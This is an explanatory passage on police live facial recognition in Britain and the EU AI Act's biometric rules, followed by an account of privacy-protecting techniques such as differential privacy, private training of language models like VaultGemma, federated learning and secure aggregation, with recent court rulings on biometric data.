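Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) gives results for each deployment. On three days in the city centre between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, cameras scanned 51,900 faces and checked them against lists of roughly 9,000 people. They produced 26 alerts, and officers recorded none of them as false. Police arrested seven people. Most of the other alerts led to a different action or to no action, so a correct match is often not grounds for arrest.

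False alerts also affect some groups more than others. In the year to September 2025 the Met scanned more than three million faces and had ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. Black people made up 13.5 percent of Londoners at the 2021 census, but probably a larger share of the crowd where the vans were parked. If 40 percent of those scanned were Black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about once in 80 times. If half were Black, this would happen about once in 18 times. The imbalance is therefore hard to dismiss, although it involves very few people.

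Essex Police paused live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* that in August the ICO called on police forces to follow its recommendations.

### The challenge to the Met's policy

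One of the Met's mistakes reached the High Court. In February 2024 a camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works with young people affected by violence, to a picture of his brother on the watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the brother was on bail over an alleged assault on Thompson.

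Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, who says she avoids protests where the cameras are in use. They argued that the Met's September 2024 policy on live facial recognition left officers too free to decide whom to look for and where, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law" as Article 8 requires. The Court of Appeal had faulted South Wales Police on the same point in 2020, in a case brought by Ed Bridges. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the technology is always unlawful.

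The High Court ruled in the Met's favour on 21 April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). According to the judgment, the Met's policy allows the cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and critical sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. The policy also sets out who may go on a watchlist and requires officers to assess whether each deployment is proportionate, including its effect on protest. The judges found that these rules limited officers' discretion enough.

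The claimants had said that the rules still covered much of London. Page describes how the Met divides the city into hexagons and counts one as a crime hotspot if its crime rate is in the top quarter for the local police command. Because the test is relative, about a quarter of the hexagons will count as hotspots however far crime falls. The test makes the policy foreseeable, which was the legal question, but not narrow.

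The court was not asked to decide whether scanning hundreds of thousands of people to make a few hundred arrests is proportionate. The claimants did not bring a discrimination claim, and the court declined to speculate about permanent cameras. Thompson intends to appeal. The Met plans to put cameras on street fixtures in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

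The police case for the cameras rests mostly on results. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) attributes 962 arrests to them in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of which were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Officers have always looked for wanted people in crowds, and software does it faster and with fewer mistakes.

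Critics reply that an officer with a photograph does not take a biometric measurement of everyone in the street. The South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that 3.5 million faces were scanned in 2025 for 1,010 arrests, about three per 10,000 scans. Big Brother Watch wants the Met to stop until Parliament legislates. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, London Assembly member Garbett (2026) urges residents to tell the government that they do not want the cameras on their streets.

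As the error rate falls, critics have to rely less on misidentifications like Thompson's and more on the loss of practical obscurity. A perfectly accurate system would still let the police find anyone they put on a watchlist, and immediate deletion protects other passers-by only as long as the policy requires it. That is a reason to put the limits in a statute, which the Met could not rewrite.

### When a search result becomes an arrest

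The worst documented errors have come from searches after the event, usually with a poor image and a very large database. In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Police searched a state photograph database using a still from the security video, and the results included an old driving licence picture of Robert Williams. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked Williams out of a photographic line-up. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams, who had not been in the shop, outside his home in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

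The line-up was almost worthless as independent confirmation, because the software had searched for someone who resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing Williams with the video was likely to see a resemblance. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 and agreed that its police would not arrest people on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. Officers elsewhere may be personally liable for such mistakes. In November 2026 a judge in a Kentucky wrongful-arrest case denied the detective immunity, so the claim against the detective can proceed.

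### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has gone further than Britain or the United States in writing specific rules. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, bans some uses of biometric data outright in Article 5, and these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover:

- AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or camera footage;
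- systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets;
- systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

The first ban describes Clearview's method almost exactly. But it may not apply to Clearview's present business, because the Act mainly covers systems sold or used in the EU, or whose output is used there. The GDPR is probably a greater legal risk for a company that scrapes Europeans' photographs and sells searches only to American police.

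Article 5 also forbids police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, which includes live facial recognition. It makes three exceptions, each only where the use is strictly necessary:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
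- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

Even then, a member state must first pass a law permitting the practice. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, after assessing the effect on fundamental rights. They need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority. In an urgent case they may start without it but must apply within 24 hours. If refused, they must stop and delete the data and results. No authority may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

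Much of what the Met did in Croydon would be unlawful under these rules, because breaching a court's conditions is not on the list of serious crimes and a crime hotspot does not count as an imminent threat to life.

The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. Under Article 26, police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The search that led to Williams may well fit this exception. The Act does prohibit untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person, and it again prohibits adverse decisions based on the output alone.

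Article 26 is part of the Act's set of duties for "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to apply to biometrics from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, police searches of recorded footage fall mainly under national law and the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement. The Article 5 limits on live identification already apply.

The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company runs them. An intelligence service could therefore use live facial recognition on the same street without meeting any of these conditions, though national law and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights would still limit it.

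## Technical protection: differential privacy, federated learning and training data

The AI Act's exemptions leave a good deal to the restraint of whoever runs the software. Computer scientists have instead tried to design systems that cannot reveal much about any one person, even to their operators.

### Adding noise to individual records

The 2015 agenda cited an early attempt, *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (2000), in which Agrawal and Srikant asked whether a company could learn accurate patterns from records that its customers had deliberately distorted. Each customer adds a random number to a sensitive value, such as an age or a salary, before sending it. The company knows how the random numbers are distributed, but not which number each customer drew.

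The company can estimate from this how many customers are in each age group. It starts by assuming that all ages are equally common. For each reported value, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each true age under that assumption, then averages these probabilities over all customers to get a better estimate. It repeats the calculation with each new estimate until the numbers stop changing.

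Agrawal and Srikant tested this on 100,000 synthetic records by training decision trees, which classify people through a series of simple questions. They defined "100 percent privacy" as enough noise to make a 95 percent confidence interval for someone's true value as wide as the whole range of values. With that much noise, the trees lost at most 5 percentage points of accuracy on three of the five classification tasks and at most 15 on the other two.

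They were concerned with consumers rather than suspects. They cited a survey in which 17 percent of web users would not give a website their data no matter what protection it offered, and another 56 percent were considerably less concerned when protection was in place. This fits the 2015 agenda's claim that people need privacy before they will supply the data.

The method's weak point is its definition of privacy, which describes a typical customer and can fail badly for an unusual one. Suppose customers' ages run from 20 to 80 and each customer adds a random number between about −32 and 32 to their age, which meets the 100 percent standard. A customer who reports 111 must be at least 79. Later researchers also showed that an analyst can sometimes filter out the noise and estimate the original values accurately.

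### Differential privacy

In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a stricter definition, which limits how much any one person's data can change the output of a computation. In its usual modern form, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

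Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) caps how much more likely one person's data can make any result. The cap is about 11 percent when ε is 0.1, but when ε is 10, a result can become 22,000 times more likely, which protects hardly anyone. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for results that exceed the cap. If δ is zero, the noisy ages exceed the cap at every ε, because an 80-year-old can report 111 and a 30-year-old cannot.

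Randomised response, a survey technique that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, satisfies differential privacy. Suppose a firm wants to know how many employees have stolen from it. Each employee privately tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the employee tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. A thief says yes with probability 3/4 and an honest employee with probability 1/4. A thief is therefore three times as likely to say yes, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero.

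If a share p of the employees are thieves, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 40 percent say yes, the firm can estimate that 30 percent have stolen. It learns much less about any individual. A manager who thought there was a 10 percent chance that a certain clerk was a thief should raise that to 25 percent if the clerk says yes.

The method reduces accuracy. With 1,000 employees, the estimate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, twice that of a survey answered honestly. Asking the same question repeatedly also weakens the protection. If the clerk answered ten times with fresh coin tosses, a thief could be 3^10, or about 59,000, times as likely as an innocent clerk to give a particular sequence of answers. Agrawal and Srikant had already recognized this danger, and had each user draw the noise once and keep it.

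The firm could get a much more accurate estimate by collecting true answers and adding noise only to the published total. At the same ε, that total would typically be off by one or two people instead of about thirty. But the firm would then hold a list of thieves, which the police could demand and hackers could steal. Randomised response is less accurate because it avoids creating such a list.

### Inference and watchlists

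Differential privacy limits what an analyst can learn from a person's own record, but not what the analyst can learn about that person from other people's records. Kosinski and colleagues could have used it in their study of Facebook likes, still found that a liking for curly fries helps predict intelligence, and then applied the finding to someone who never took part. Dwork and others regard this as a virtue, since a method that hid all such patterns would make research pointless. However, it leaves people largely unprotected against such inferences.

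Differential privacy also cannot restrain a system whose purpose is to single someone out. Suppose a camera raises an alert for 90 percent of the wanted people who pass, and for one in 470,000 of the others, as in Croydon. An alert is then about 420,000 times as likely for a wanted person as for a stranger, which corresponds to an ε of about 13. To bring ε down to ln 3 while still catching 90 percent, the camera would have to flag at least 70 percent of strangers. It misses 10 percent of wanted people, and an ε of ln 3 allows strangers to pass without an alert at no more than three times that rate. A council could publish differentially private counts of pedestrians, but a watchlist search with the same protection would flag too many strangers to be useful.

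### Memorisation in trained models

The technique is more promising for the data that developers use to train AI models. As a language model learns to predict text, it sometimes memorises passages closely enough to reproduce them. Recovering these passages from the finished model is called extraction. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported finding 604 passages copied from training data in 1,800 outputs of OpenAI's GPT-2. Some included people's names and contact details.

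Membership inference is a subtler threat, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, often from how confident the model's predictions are for that record. If a hospital trained a model only on its HIV patients, correctly inferring that someone's record was used would reveal their diagnosis, even if the model never reproduced any of their file.

Differential privacy limits both. If an attacker mistakes a share f of the records outside the training data for training records, the attacker can correctly identify a share of at most e^ε · f + δ of the actual training records. With an ε of 2, a negligible δ and a false positive rate of 1 percent, that is about 7 percent.

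### Training a model with differential privacy

Developers usually train a neural network by computing a gradient, a long list of small changes to the model's parameters that would improve its predictions on some examples. The private version, which Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google described in 2016, repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples and compute a separate gradient for each.
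2. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any that is longer than a fixed length C. No single example can then move the model far.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, divide by the batch size and change the model accordingly.
4. Calculate the privacy loss from all the steps together, to make sure that the total stays within the chosen ε and δ.

Google used this method to train *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with one billion parameters. Amer Sinha, Thomas Mesnard, Ryan McKenna and colleagues described it as the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 text sequences in each batch. Batches have to be this large because the noise must hide each sequence's contribution without obscuring what the sequences have in common.

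Some developers apply differential privacy only when they adapt an existing model to a new task. *VaultGemma* warns that this gives a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal details from its original training data.

VaultGemma's guarantee is an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This δ is weaker than it looks because of the size of the training data. The 13 trillion tokens, or word fragments, make roughly 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. The δ is therefore about one divided by the number of sequences, and a program that published one random sequence in full could meet the guarantee. The noise added in training VaultGemma does not fail this drastically, but the guarantee alone does not establish that.

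A more serious weakness is that the guarantee protects individual sequences rather than people. Someone whose address appears on 50 web pages may be in 50 sequences, and the protection weakens with each one. Google's sampling could also include a single document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. With seven copies, the ε for that document's text rises from 2 to 14, and the cap on the ratio rises to more than a million.

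The team also tested for memorisation directly. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from the training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50, counting both exact copies and near-copies that differed by up to 10 percent. The test detected memorisation in all the earlier Gemma models but none in VaultGemma. This is encouraging, but a true rate of three in a million could still produce no hits in a sample of this size, and would mean some 38,000 memorised sequences across the full training data. The test would also miss a memorised phone number if the model got the rest of the passage wrong.

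VaultGemma pays for this protection with much weaker performance:

| Benchmark (percent) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The team estimates that private training yields models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Some of the gap probably reflects improvements in Gemma 3's design, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe. But the large loss on trivia makes sense, because the training procedure treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail about one person.

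Even a model trained with perfect privacy can interpret data that someone gives it later. Lermen and colleagues used language models to identify forum users from posts they gave the models, and private training would have done little to prevent that.

### Federated learning

Federated learning tries to avoid gathering the training data in the first place. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging, in 2016. A central server sends the current model to a group of phones or hospitals. Each trains its copy for a while on its own data and returns the changed parameters, and the server averages them, giving more weight to participants with more data:

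w_new = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k is the set of parameters from participant k, n_k is that participant's number of examples and n is the total across all participants. If a hospital with 3,000 patients returns 0.8 for a parameter and one with 1,000 returns 0.4, the new value is 0.7. The server then sends out the new model and the cycle starts again, while the patients' files stay in the hospitals.

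The model updates that leave the device can reveal a lot about the user's data. In a simple keyboard model, the parameters for a given word may change only if the user typed that word, so an update can show which words the user typed. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han at MIT showed that they could reconstruct training images almost exactly from the gradients of small batches.

Secure aggregation, which Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017, hides individual updates from the server. Every pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have updates of 5, 2 and 8. Ana and Ben share the number 40, Ana and Carla 17, and Ben and Carla 9. Ana sends 5 + 40 + 17 = 62, Ben sends 2 − 40 + 9 = −29, and Carla sends 8 − 17 − 9 = −18. When the server adds these, the shared numbers cancel, giving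 the correct total of 15 without revealing who contributed what. The real protocol also works when some phones drop out halfway.

The total can still reveal information about an individual if the group is small or the server controls most of its members, and the finished model can still memorise training data. Developers therefore often add differential privacy. These techniques do not limit how the model is used afterwards. A company could train a face recognition network without any photographs leaving its users' phones, then sell it to a police force for use on street cameras.

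### Legal responsibility for data a company cannot read

Keeping data on the device, or encrypting it, may protect people. Two 2026 rulings under the Illinois biometric privacy law, which was also used against Clearview, suggest that whether it also ends a company's legal duties depends on where the data is.

Samsung's photo gallery computes a face template for each person in a user's pictures and groups the pictures by face. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, the federal appeals court in Chicago held on 7 August that the law applies only to a company that controls the biometric data. The plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that templates left users' devices or that Samsung could access them. The plaintiffs argued that Samsung controlled the software and that users could not switch the feature off. Judge Lee replied that the maker of a camera lucida, an optical aid for drawing portraits,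 does not possess the faces its customers sketch.

Apple's Photos app does something similar but also syncs data to Apple's servers. As Swift (2026) reported, Apple argued that it never controlled this data because end-to-end encryption protected it. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel disagreed on 30 September. According to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026), she held that a company controls data it can lock, move or delete, even if it cannot read that data.

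Rosenstengel did not find Apple liable, and she dismissed the claims that concerned only cropped pictures of faces. Nobody disputes that Apple neither published a retention policy for the feature nor obtained written consent, so the case depends largely on three questions she left open: whether the app's "faceprints" are scans of face geometry under the statute, whether they can identify anyone, and whether Apple controls those that stay on the device.

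On-device processing therefore seems to be a good defence in Illinois so far, while encryption on the company's servers seems to be a poor one. The distinction makes sense for a duty to publish a deletion policy, because a company that can delete data can follow such a policy even if the data is encrypted. It is a weaker guide to risk, since a thief could not use properly encrypted faceprints. Neither approach helps the friends and strangers in the pictures, because the phone's owner can sort them by face without asking them.

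### When a trained model counts as anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, and that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. The Board rejected the argument that a model is anonymous simply because it consists of numbers.

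A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to document the claim, and the Board lists differential privacy and resistance to extraction and membership inference among the relevant evidence. VaultGemma's developers could make a fairly strong argument, though its weakest part would be that the privacy guarantee covers a single training sequence rather than all the data about a person. A model built to supply information about the people in its training data cannot qualify as anonymous. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but the resulting model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, which gives developers a reason to invest in these techniques.

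A developer also needs a legal ground for the training itself. Many rely on "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent if it is necessary for a lawful purpose that people's rights do not outweigh. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would have written this ground for AI into a new Article 88c. It would also have added an exception for sensitive data included incidentally in training sets, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which supported both changes.

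The member states at first opposed Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described a draft of 15 April that rejected it. But the position the Council agreed on 21 October would let developers train and run AI on personal data under legitimate interest, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*. Developers often rely on that ground already, but the legality of doing so has been disputed. According to White, the Council also wants to allow some training on sensitive data, with safeguards. The privacy group noyb called the plan "digital expropriation".

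None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The member states have also proposed new rules and technical guidance on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. The guidance will have to address language models that can identify people from their writing.

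Under the Council's text, people could still object to the use of their data. This right is most useful before training begins, when a developer can leave a record out, but few people will know by then that their data will be used. After training, reliably removing one person's influence usually requires retraining the model.
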